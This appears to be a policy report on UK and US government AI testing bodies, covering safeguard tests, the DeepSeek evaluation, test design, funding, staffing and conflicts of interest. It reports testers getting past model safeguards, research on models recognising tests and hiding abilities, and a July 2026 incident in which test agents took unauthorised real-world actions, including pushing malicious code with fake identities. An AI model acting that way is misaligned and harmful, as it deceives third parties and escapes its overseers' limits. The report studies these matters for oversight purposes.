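AISI tested the safeguards meant to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The company said it responded by changing its engineering, its filters and how it enforces its policies.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments access to the filters that guard its Claude models against misuse. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers found several ways around the filters, including some that worked across many different harmful requests. It said it closed the specific gaps and, after one finding, restructured the safeguards.

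These are the clearest cases of a company changing its product because of a government test, but the accounts come from the companies themselves, and each had a reason to present the work as a success. Their reports that testers found serious flaws are easy to believe, since neither company gains much by inventing one. Someone who did not make the repairs would need to test whether they worked, and even a successful repair stops only the attacks that the testers found.

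### The DeepSeek evaluations

The US center conducted its best-known evaluation without partnering with the developer. In September 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese AI, the center published a comparison of American models with downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

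According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

- Malicious instructions were 12 times more likely to hijack R1-0528 than the American models.
- In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, DeepSeek's "most secure" model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests. The American figure was 8 per cent.
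- DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best, for similar performance.

Several of these numbers need more context. "Twelve times more likely" could describe a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96, and a company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which. The cost figure covers only one American model, and prices change quickly. A test of Chinese Communist Party narratives cannot show whether American models favour American narratives.

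A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add filters around it, whereas anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can run them without filters. The 94 per cent compliance rate is therefore a realistic warning for someone planning to use the downloaded model, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's engineers train models less carefully than their American rivals do.

Critics also objected to how the findings were presented. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Lutnick called reliance on them "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political. He said it presented the ordinary weaknesses of open models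 as a national threat without showing any back door or secret transfer of data.

The center can reasonably answer part of this criticism. It did not need to find a back door to show that a model was easy to hijack, and a model that follows an attacker's instructions endangers its user whatever the developer intended. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open, so the comparison was not entirely between open and closed models. The center also quoted the compliance rate for DeepSeek's most secure model, which made the gap between the Chinese and American models look smallest.

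British results support the claim about performance, at least in cybersecurity. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. All three DeepSeek models came out in that period, though AISI's figure covers open models in general. By July 2026, AISI had found an open model that was only 4 to 7 months behind.

The finding that DeepSeek trailed is probably right, and the security results deserve attention. But the evaluator's minister wants American companies to win, so the evaluator already has to persuade readers that it would publish a result that looked bad for one of them. Using language like "adversary AI" was a mistake because it makes readers harder to persuade.

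A later evaluation used a better format. In July 2026 the center and AISI jointly conducted what they called a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts exploit-development scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals, so readers can see which differences between models might be due to chance. Involving a second government also gives some protection against national bias, although Britain is a close American ally.

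### Why a low score can mislead

A test can make a model look weaker than it is, usually because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave the model inadequate tools or stopped it too early. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

To measure progress, AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. It deliberately holds models back in these tests, limiting each to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple set of tools, so that results from different years remain comparable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

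The token limit affects the results. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit and, once AISI removed the limit, solved the sixth on every attempt. Someone who saw only the results with the limit would have thought that GPT-5.5 could not solve the sixth task reliably.

AISI acknowledges other weaknesses in the estimate. It timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The longest tasks have become too easy to show where the newest models start to fail. However, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from the separate software tests of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The claim that ability has grown quickly is therefore much more certain than any particular figure for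 the newest models.

Poor elicitation matters most when an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something, since the testers' methods may have caused the failure. When a model succeeds, better tools could only have made it succeed more often or faster. Evaluators who report a failure should state how many tokens and what tools the model had, and how much time the testers spent on it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to do worse.

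A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some findings far more than others. A model cannot break into a simulated network by pretending, so a success in Zero Energy is valid whether or not the model knew the company was fictional. A failure is less conclusive, because the model might have held back. Recognition matters most in tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what a model would do when it believes the consequences are real. A model that recognises such a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

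### The AISI incident of July 2026

Uncertainty about what a model believed became a practical problem for AISI in 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of its cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.

AISI had been comparing two ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber filters. The unsanctioned actions happened in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept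 it, but the volunteer refused.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect. It also admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The 10 runs are a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave like this. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was solvable as intended.

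AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they thought they were in a fictional scenario, and its early evidence was mixed. Either possibility would be worrying, but the remedies would differ. A model that knowingly deceives real people needs different training, while one that mistakes the real world for a game might need clearer instructions and a closed network.

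Outlook Business' *Fake Identities, Malicious Code* includes the companies' responses, as reported by Reuters. Anthropic confirmed that its agent was involved and began its own investigation. OpenAI said that its agent had used the internet in ways the test instructions prohibited. AISI's account differs, saying that nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

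The incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the power of the companies' products, though Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected one. GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and AISI's report is embarrassing mainly to AISI. The institute conceded that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. The activity continued for up to three days before general security monitoring noticed it, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

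AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the people they had contacted, and it began searching past tests for similar behaviour. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made those changes and could resume most testing, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI later ran Zero Energy without internet access.

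AISI investigated itself first. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover.

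## Staff, money and computing power

GPT-6 Astra's runs of Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours. To have a person watch one such run from start to finish, AISI would need to fill six eight-hour shifts with people who can tell an ordinary attack on the practice network from an attempt to leave it. Skilled people are probably the largest cost in government testing, and the evaluator has to pay them even in weeks when no company sends a model.

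### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs staff to build its tests. They decide what a model would have to do to show a dangerous ability, turn that into tasks, and check that a capable model could solve the tasks as written. Even good tests stop being useful, as The Last Ones and Zero Energy both did in 2026. An evaluator that stopped building tests for a year would have few left that could tell new models apart.

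Specialists in biology, chemistry and cyber security judge whether a model's answers would work outside the test. One wrong temperature can make a laboratory procedure useless, and a software engineer would probably not notice the error. Each subject needs at least two specialists so that they can check each other's judgement.

Software engineers connect the model to the tests, keep the practice networks running and record what happened. The network and infrastructure faults in Zero Energy were engineering problems, so hiring more biologists would not have prevented them.

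Some of these people also need security clearances for secret tests. In the United States, a clearance normally requires citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers, and the background investigation can take months. The rooms and computers approved for secret work cost money even when no test is running.

The price of computing power depends on where the model runs. If the company hosts the model, the evaluator pays for the tokens it uses, or the company waives the charge. If the evaluator holds the weights or runs the model on a classified system, it needs enough specialised chips to run the whole model, and more to fine-tune it.

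### How AISI and the US center compare

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million for each financial year and more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams, according to its *About* page. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's national research machines. Other researchers share those machines, so the £1.5 billion is not an addition to AISI's budget. But priority access is very useful to AISI because it may have a model for only a few days.

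The US center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In a letter to the appropriations committees that spring, House members (2026) put NIST's funding at $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI research and measurement. The center therefore gets about half of one per cent of NIST's money. Congress allotted "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, so NIST could give the center less. None of these US figures includes a reserved share of national computing power like Britain's.

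The center does not appear to publish its headcount. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the center. If that ratio is based on AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, the center had around 30. Transformer does not say which staff it counted, and the estimate would be higher if it counted all of AISI's staff.

Pay differs less than the budgets do. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At $1.33 to the pound, the top of that range is about $193,000, just below that year's $195,200 cap on ordinary US federal salaries. Britain has built the larger team by funding more posts rather than by offering senior specialists much more than Washington could, and it has also given its staff more computing power.

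### Why the published ratios disagree

Transformer reported that Britain's AISI had almost six times the center's funding. In November, AP put the center's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both figures are roughly right because they count different US funding.

At the same exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million. Transformer counted about $15 million for the center that year, made up of its $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Dividing 88 by 15 gives 5.9, or "almost six". AP counted only the $10 million appropriation, which is closer to one-ninth of $88 million than one-eighth, but a slightly different exchange rate or rounding would explain the difference.

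The $15 million figure better reflects how much testing the center could do in 2026, since it could spend the loan, but Congress has committed $10 million to the work.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help federal agencies replace old computer systems. Since May 2025 the administration has preferred full repayment, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and IT needs, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Repaying all $10 million over five years would cost the center $2 million a year, a fifth of its present appropriation. The center also cannot count on a second loan, because Congress gave the whole fund only $5 million in fiscal 2026 and committees in both chambers have proposed the same for 2027.

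### H.R. 9363

The main attempt to secure the center's future is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans. In January, he had argued that the country should not have "every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

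The committee worked from a replacement text dated 22 June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of enactment, which would give the American body its fourth name, and to appoint a director within three months. The director would then have several duties:

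- setting up voluntary agreements under which companies outside adversary countries let the center test their systems, in classified settings where needed
- evaluating American systems and those of foreign adversaries, and comparing the two
- testing and improving defences against jailbreaks, theft of models, tampering and similar attacks
- helping NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards
- publishing, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems the law covers.

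The last duty would be a real improvement on the unpublished August framework.

The director would also have a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The center would have no power to regulate.

The confidentiality terms strongly favour the companies. The public could not use a freedom of information request to obtain what a company shares. The center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activity. These terms would reassure a developer that fears its partner will become its regulator. They also weaken a separate clause that lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". An evaluation of an unreleased model would be hard to write up without information the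 company supplied, so the company could probably block publication of much of it. The center could publish more freely about models that anyone can download.

Under the bill, the Secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST but doesn't have to, although Transformer described the bill as calling for the study. The study would consider moving the center to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there, and would recommend what powers and funding it should have. Some lawmakers have discussed placing the center in the Department of Energy, War or State, but the study in the bill covers only options within Commerce.

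The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but an authorisation only permits spending. The appropriations committees decide each year how much money to provide, so Congress could authorise $20 million and then provide $10 million.

The section would also expire five years after enactment. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. Five years is much longer than the center can count on now, but a specialist deciding whether to leave a permanent job might still take the expiry date into account.

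The House Science Committee's *Opening Statement*, its record of the meeting, gives the vote as 29 to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. They withdrew amendments that would have raised the authorisation to $100 million, dealt with the repayment of loans, and let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed.

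Reports give two explanations for why the $100 million proposal failed, and both may well be true. FedScoop reported that Obernolte withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

By 17 September the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte said that day that the parts of his AI package could go into a single bill for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate would also have to pass it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a member must reintroduce it.

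Democrats won both chambers in November. A unanimous committee vote suggests that the new majority would not object to the center itself, but the wider package may be split up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner, was rewriting the package's main safety bill and might proceed without him.

### How many models a budget can test

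For a rough comparison of the competing sums, suppose the center spends 30 per cent of its money on computing and each post costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and office space. With $10 million, it could spend $3 million on computing and pay for about 23 people. With $100 million, it could spend $30 million on computing and pay for about 233.

Suppose a third of them test models, while the rest build tests, write standards, run the computers, and handle security and management. Suppose also that a full evaluation, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry with the safeguards on and off, takes eight testers four weeks, and that each tester works 44 weeks a year.

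| Yearly budget | Computing | Posts | Testers | Full evaluations a year | Full evaluations at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | $3 million | 23 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | $4.5 million | 35 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | $6 million | 47 | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | $30 million | 233 | 78 | 107 | 9 |

All of these assumptions are open to question, and some can be checked.

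The cost of a post looks about right for a senior specialist on ordinary federal pay. A salary of $195,200, plus a third for benefits, comes to about $260,000, which leaves $40,000 for everything else. Junior staff would cost less. If the average were $400,000 instead, $10 million would pay for 17 people, or 12 if computing also took half the budget. The same calculation for AISI's £66 million gives about 205 posts, which is plausible for a body with more than 100 technical staff and several other teams.

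The right share for computing is harder to judge, and 30 per cent may be too much for a center that mostly tests models on the companies' own machines. One GPT-6 Astra run of Zero Energy cost $429, and at that price $3 million would buy almost 7,000 runs. Fifty attempts with each of two versions of a model, enough to detect a large difference reliably, would cost about $43,000, or one-seventh of the cost of a post. The price of tokens is therefore a poor reason to stop at ten attempts, and a shortage of time or staff is a better one. However, a center that ran frontier models on its own classified machines could easily need more than $3 million.

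The number of evaluations is the weakest estimate, because nobody has published how many working weeks one takes. The center's record is a partial check. It signed its first company agreements in 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly 20 a year. The table estimates that its budget would support 11 to 16 full evaluations a year, so many of the 40 were presumably narrower than the full evaluation assumed here. A larger budget does not necessarily mean more models, since the better-funded AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year. It may have spent more effort on each one.

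The last column probably matters more than the yearly total. Companies do not space their launches evenly, and under Executive Order 14409 the government gets a model for 30 days at most. A center with eight testers can give one model a full evaluation in that time. If a rival company sends another in the same two weeks, the center has to split the team, drop some subjects or make one company wait, and a company that takes part voluntarily and has already announced its launch is unlikely to wait. Doubling the budget to $20 million would let the center evaluate two models at once, so it would have to make that choice in far fewer weeks.

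### The case for $100 million

Obernolte told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. An earlier draft of his AI package had authorised that sum for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At the hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the center needed more resources but did not name a figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money, AP reported, though it would benefit from quicker and more expert reviews of its own products.

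None of this is a costed plan. The best evidence for Obernolte's figure comes from Britain, where AISI does similar work on the equivalent of $88 million, not counting its access to national computers, and has published far more about its findings than the center has. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better", and the table suggests he is right.

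Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government may not need 107 full evaluations a year. A center with enough money for that many could instead build harder tests before the old ones became too easy, run each test often enough to tell two versions of a model apart, and keep its own classified computers.

Hiring is a more serious problem. To grow from about 35 posts to 233, the center would need to hire roughly 200 specialists, and the companies and the British government are recruiting from the same pool. It could not find them in a year without lowering its standards or giving most of the money to contractors. Raising funding to $100 million over three or four years, with Congress checking each year how many posts the center had filled, would be easier to defend than a tenfold rise at once. The annual report in H.R. 9363 would help, since it has to cover the center's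 budget, goals and staffing gaps.

### Finding the people

At the July hearing, Kratsios said the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. There are several ways to address this, most of which cost less than matching the companies' pay.

**Special pay.** H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary, about $289,000 in 2025. That is about $95,000 above the ordinary ceiling, so the extra pay for all 15 would total at most about $1.4 million a year. This is cheap for what it offers, but it covers fewer than a third of the posts that $20 million would pay for, and AI companies can still offer more. Colleagues who do similar work for less may also resent it. NIST already has some authority to hire critical technical experts, which a Senate bill would extend to 2035,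 according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

**Tours of duty.** Kratsios wants talented people to come for a limited period and then return to their careers. Someone who would never join the civil service permanently might come for two years. The drawback is turnover. If a recruit on a two-year tour spends the first six months waiting for a clearance and learning the tests, the center pays for 24 months but gets only 18 months of full work. A post with a $300,000 annual budget then costs $400,000 per year of full work. When the recruit leaves, the center also loses knowledge of past tests, such as why one gave an odd result. Tours suit people with recent knowledge of how companies train models, but permanent staff should look after the tests and records.

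**Secondments.** Another agency, a university or a foreign counterpart can lend the center an expert while still paying some or all of the salary. Someone from an intelligence agency may already have a security clearance. But the lender can recall its employee, most likely in a crisis when both organisations need the same skills. A loan from an AI company would also create a conflict of interest. H.R. 9363 would allow exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries, and would require the annual report to assess rotations and fellowships.

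**Contractors.** An outside firm can supply a whole team quickly. *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (Scale AI, 2026) proposes that firms like Scale run the tests as well as build them, and that the government interpret the results. It argues that this could begin at once, without new legislation. Scale sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. The center would pay for the firm's profit as well as its staff, and the skill of building tests would stay with the firm when the contract ended. Without that skill, the center would also struggle to judge the tests it buys. Contracts work best for a defined piece of work, such as a set of chemistry questions, that the center's own specialists can check.

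**National laboratories.** The Department of Energy's laboratories employ weapons scientists who already have clearances, and they have the secure buildings and large computers that the center would otherwise need to build. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. Using the laboratories is the most sensible way to test for nuclear risks, and probably for some biological and chemical risks. But they normally charge for their people's time and overheads, and their own programmes come first. An expert on pathogens may also still need an engineer from the center to get reliable answers from a language model.

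**Fees from industry.** If the center's five partner companies equally shared the cost of raising its budget from $20 million to $100 million, each would pay $16 million a year. They could afford it, and taxpayers would not have to pay for testing a private company's product. H.R. 9363 contains no such fee. If the fee were voluntary, a company that disliked its results could stop both paying and submitting models, so an unfavorable evaluation could force the center to dismiss staff. Congress could reduce that risk by making the fee compulsory by law and sending the money through the Treasury. The fee would have to rise with a company's size, because a flat $16 million would be a heavy burden on a small developer.

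## Dependence on AI companies and contractors

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them. The companies supply the unreleased models, most of the information about how those models work, and many of the people who know how to test them. Contractors that write tests for the government may also sell services to the same companies. This dependence can give even a tester who wants only to protect the public a good reason to soften a report.

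### What a harsh report costs

A company can leave the US testing agreements at any time, as The Next Web reported when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined. It can therefore retaliate against a critical report by refusing to submit its next model for testing.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a company's safeguards, and the company would prefer a vague report. A blunt report would do 6 units of public good, because customers could protect themselves. Each future model the company submits is worth 4 units, because the evaluator can find its flaws before release. The evaluator values each future model at 80 per cent of the one before, since the partnership might end anyway. All future access is then worth 4 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 16 units.

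A blunt report gains 6 units but loses 16 if the company withdraws. If the probability of withdrawal is *p*, the expected loss is 16*p*, so the evaluator should publish the blunt report only when *p* is below 37.5 per cent.

Now suppose the law guarantees access worth 3 of the 4 units. The company can still withhold voluntary help, such as its engineers' time, but that is worth only 1 unit per model, or 4 units in total.

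| Chance of retaliation | Expected loss if all access is voluntary | Expected loss with a legal right of access | Choice when a blunt report gains 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.4 | Publish in both cases |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | Publish in both cases |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | Publish only with the legal right |
| 100% | 16 | 4 | Publish only with the legal right |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the evaluator has more to lose as its access becomes more useful, so a successful partnership can produce more bias than a poor one. A weak legal right to access may not prevent this bias. If the law guaranteed only half the value of access and retaliation were certain, the evaluator would stand to lose 8 units and would still soften its report. The European Commission's powers have a similar gap before a model is released, when access is most useful.

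Softening some reports also makes the others less useful. If 20 of 100 models have a serious weakness, and the evaluator finds all 20 but plays down half of them, readers see 90 reassuring reports and cannot tell which 10 are wrong.

A company that retaliated by leaving a scheme all its main rivals have joined would look bad and might invite regulation, although The Next Web noted that the administration's preference for light regulation makes that threat less convincing. It would more likely retaliate quietly, by delivering the next model a week late or sending fewer engineers to meetings. The evaluator could not easily tell whether the company was punishing it or was just busy.

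No company has publicly withdrawn from testing by AISI or the US center over a critical report. This is only slightly reassuring, because an evaluator that softens its reports gives companies little reason to withdraw. Britain offers somewhat better evidence. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. So some of AISI's critical findings reach the public, even though its access is voluntary. Neither report listed any that the US center had discovered. The center may have found fewer, or found some that nobody published.

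A legal right of access before release would be the best safeguard. Without one, the evaluator and the company should agree before testing starts, when neither knows the result, on what the evaluator may publish. For every major release, the evaluator should also publish whether the company submitted the model, what access it gave, and the testing time. Outsiders could then see if a company's cooperation fell sharply after a bad report.

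### Hiring from the companies

In April 2024 the US center appointed Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, as its head of AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. He still held the post in July 2026. AISI has also hired from AI companies.

Former employees may still own shares in a company they test, or have friends there whose explanations they accept too readily. They may also hope to go back. Research on other public bodies suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients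 against the agency had generally been tougher while at the agency. A tester might similarly impress a future employer by finding flaws that others missed.

#### The American and British rules

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. An evaluation of one company's model would almost certainly count as such a matter. The law also applies if the matter would affect the finances of a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A long-standing exemption allows employees to hold up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares when a matter involves specific companies, but it does not cover shares in a private company. A separate ethics rule normally bars new employees, for a year, from working on matters involving a recent employer, unless their agency authorises them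 to take part.

Former officials may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter they personally worked on. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. Neither rule stops testers from joining a company whose model they have just tested, as long as they do not contact the government on its behalf.

British civil servants must declare shares they could make more valuable through their official position, and must follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. They may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. For up to two years after they leave, the Business Appointment Rules may require them to seek permission for a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or limit what they do. These rules specifically address the risk that a former official will give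 a new employer sensitive information about its competitors. That makes them a better fit for AI testing than the American rules, though junior staff need permission only in some circumstances and departments have few ways to enforce conditions on people who have left.

#### Why equity is difficult

AI companies pay many researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the researcher earns them gradually. A researcher who receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves for government after two, would have earned only half of them.

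She keeps the $2 million in shares that have vested. If the company is private, she may be unable to sell them until it allows a sale, and she cannot test its models while she holds them. The US government can let her postpone the tax on a sale, but it cannot find her a buyer. A blind trust does not help much either, because until the trustee sells the shares, she knows the trust holds them.

She normally loses the other $2 million, so she has nothing to declare. But the loss gives her a strong reason to return to the company, which could offer her a new grant. American law treats that prospect as a conflict of interest once she starts negotiating or has an arrangement with the company, but not while she only hopes for an offer. Other recruits will notice that Collin Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock to direct the US center, a job he held for four days.

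The company might instead let her unvested shares keep vesting while she works for the government. She would then have a financial interest she could not sell in a company she might be asked to criticise. American ethics rules require a two-year recusal after some unusual payments of more than $10,000 from a former employer, but they may not cover payments made under the company's normal scheme.

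An evaluator who owns shares in one AI company also has a conflict of interest when she tests its rivals' models. If she held $2 million in OpenAI stock, she could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Recusing her only from work on OpenAI's models would therefore not be enough, but extending the recusal to every competitor would leave her with few models to test.

#### The case for hiring them anyway

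Excluding people with industry experience would remove much of the skill the evaluator needs. People who have trained large models know how to draw out abilities that an outsider would miss. A team without them would be more independent, but its inexperience could lead to falsely reassuring results, which would also favour the company.

Recusal slows a small team down. In the earlier example, a center with eight testers took four weeks to do a full evaluation. If three of them were recused because they had recently left the company whose model was under test, the other five would need more than six weeks, longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

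Governments should therefore keep hiring from the companies, but require testers to sell or surrender their shares in AI developers before they start. Recruits who can't sell could build tests or train colleagues instead of judging models. At least one person who has never worked for the company being evaluated should check each important finding. Testers should also wait six months before joining a company whose model they have recently evaluated, and the government should pay them during that time. At the ordinary US federal pay ceiling, this would cost about $98,000 a person, which is a lot for a center with $10 million but less harmful than losing the trust of every other company.

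### Information from the company

The company chooses which version of the model testers receive, writes the documents they use to understand it, and may also supply some of the tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues acknowledge in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that companies have much of the necessary expertise and can often build tests cheaply, but warn that these companies have an interest in favourable results. They also cite research showing that developers can prompt or train a model to hide an ability or to hit a chosen score.

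A company can mislead an evaluator without cheating. Its engineers will naturally write tests for the dangers they have thought about and fixed. If government testers start from those tests, they may overlook the same dangers the engineers missed.

Company results are still useful if the evaluator checks a random sample. Suppose a company reports 200 results and 20 are wrong. If the evaluator repeated 20 tests chosen at random, it would have an almost 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error. That figure would not hold if the company chose the 20 tests. Random checks cannot reveal a danger that nobody tested for, so the evaluator also needs tests of its own.

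Some of the most useful information comes from conversations with employees, who know which results surprised them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how easily evaluators can lose this source. The company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

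Public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, and the evaluators were private organisations. But employees who fear dismissal will also tell government testers less. Testing agreements should name the people who may answer testers' questions freely, and bar the company from punishing them for doing so.

A company may also ask to read a draft report. It has good reasons to, because it can correct mistakes and point out details that would help an attacker, but it can also press for milder language. For example, "the safeguards failed in 12 of 20 attempts" might become "the safeguards showed some limitations", which is still true but much less useful.

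The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lets an agency comment on a draft and prints the agency's written response with the final report. An AI evaluator could do the same for the company whose model it evaluates. It should accept only changes that correct factual errors or address security risks, set a short deadline for comments, and keep a record of every change the company requests. The company could still disagree in public, but it would not control the evaluator's wording.

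### Scale AI and DualChem

The US center's best-known contractor is Scale AI, which sells training data, testing and AI applications. The two signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. As Scale AI described the original plan, a developer of any size could have Scale test its model and then decide whether to share the results with the center. This would make testing easier for small companies but would also let a developer withhold a bad result from the government.

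The first benchmark, DualChem, followed 20 months later. Its 600 questions concern laboratory chemistry that could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon, so a model cannot just refuse everything that sounds alarming. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the more than 30 models tested answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67 per cent. Models often identified a question's potential for harm and answered it anyway.

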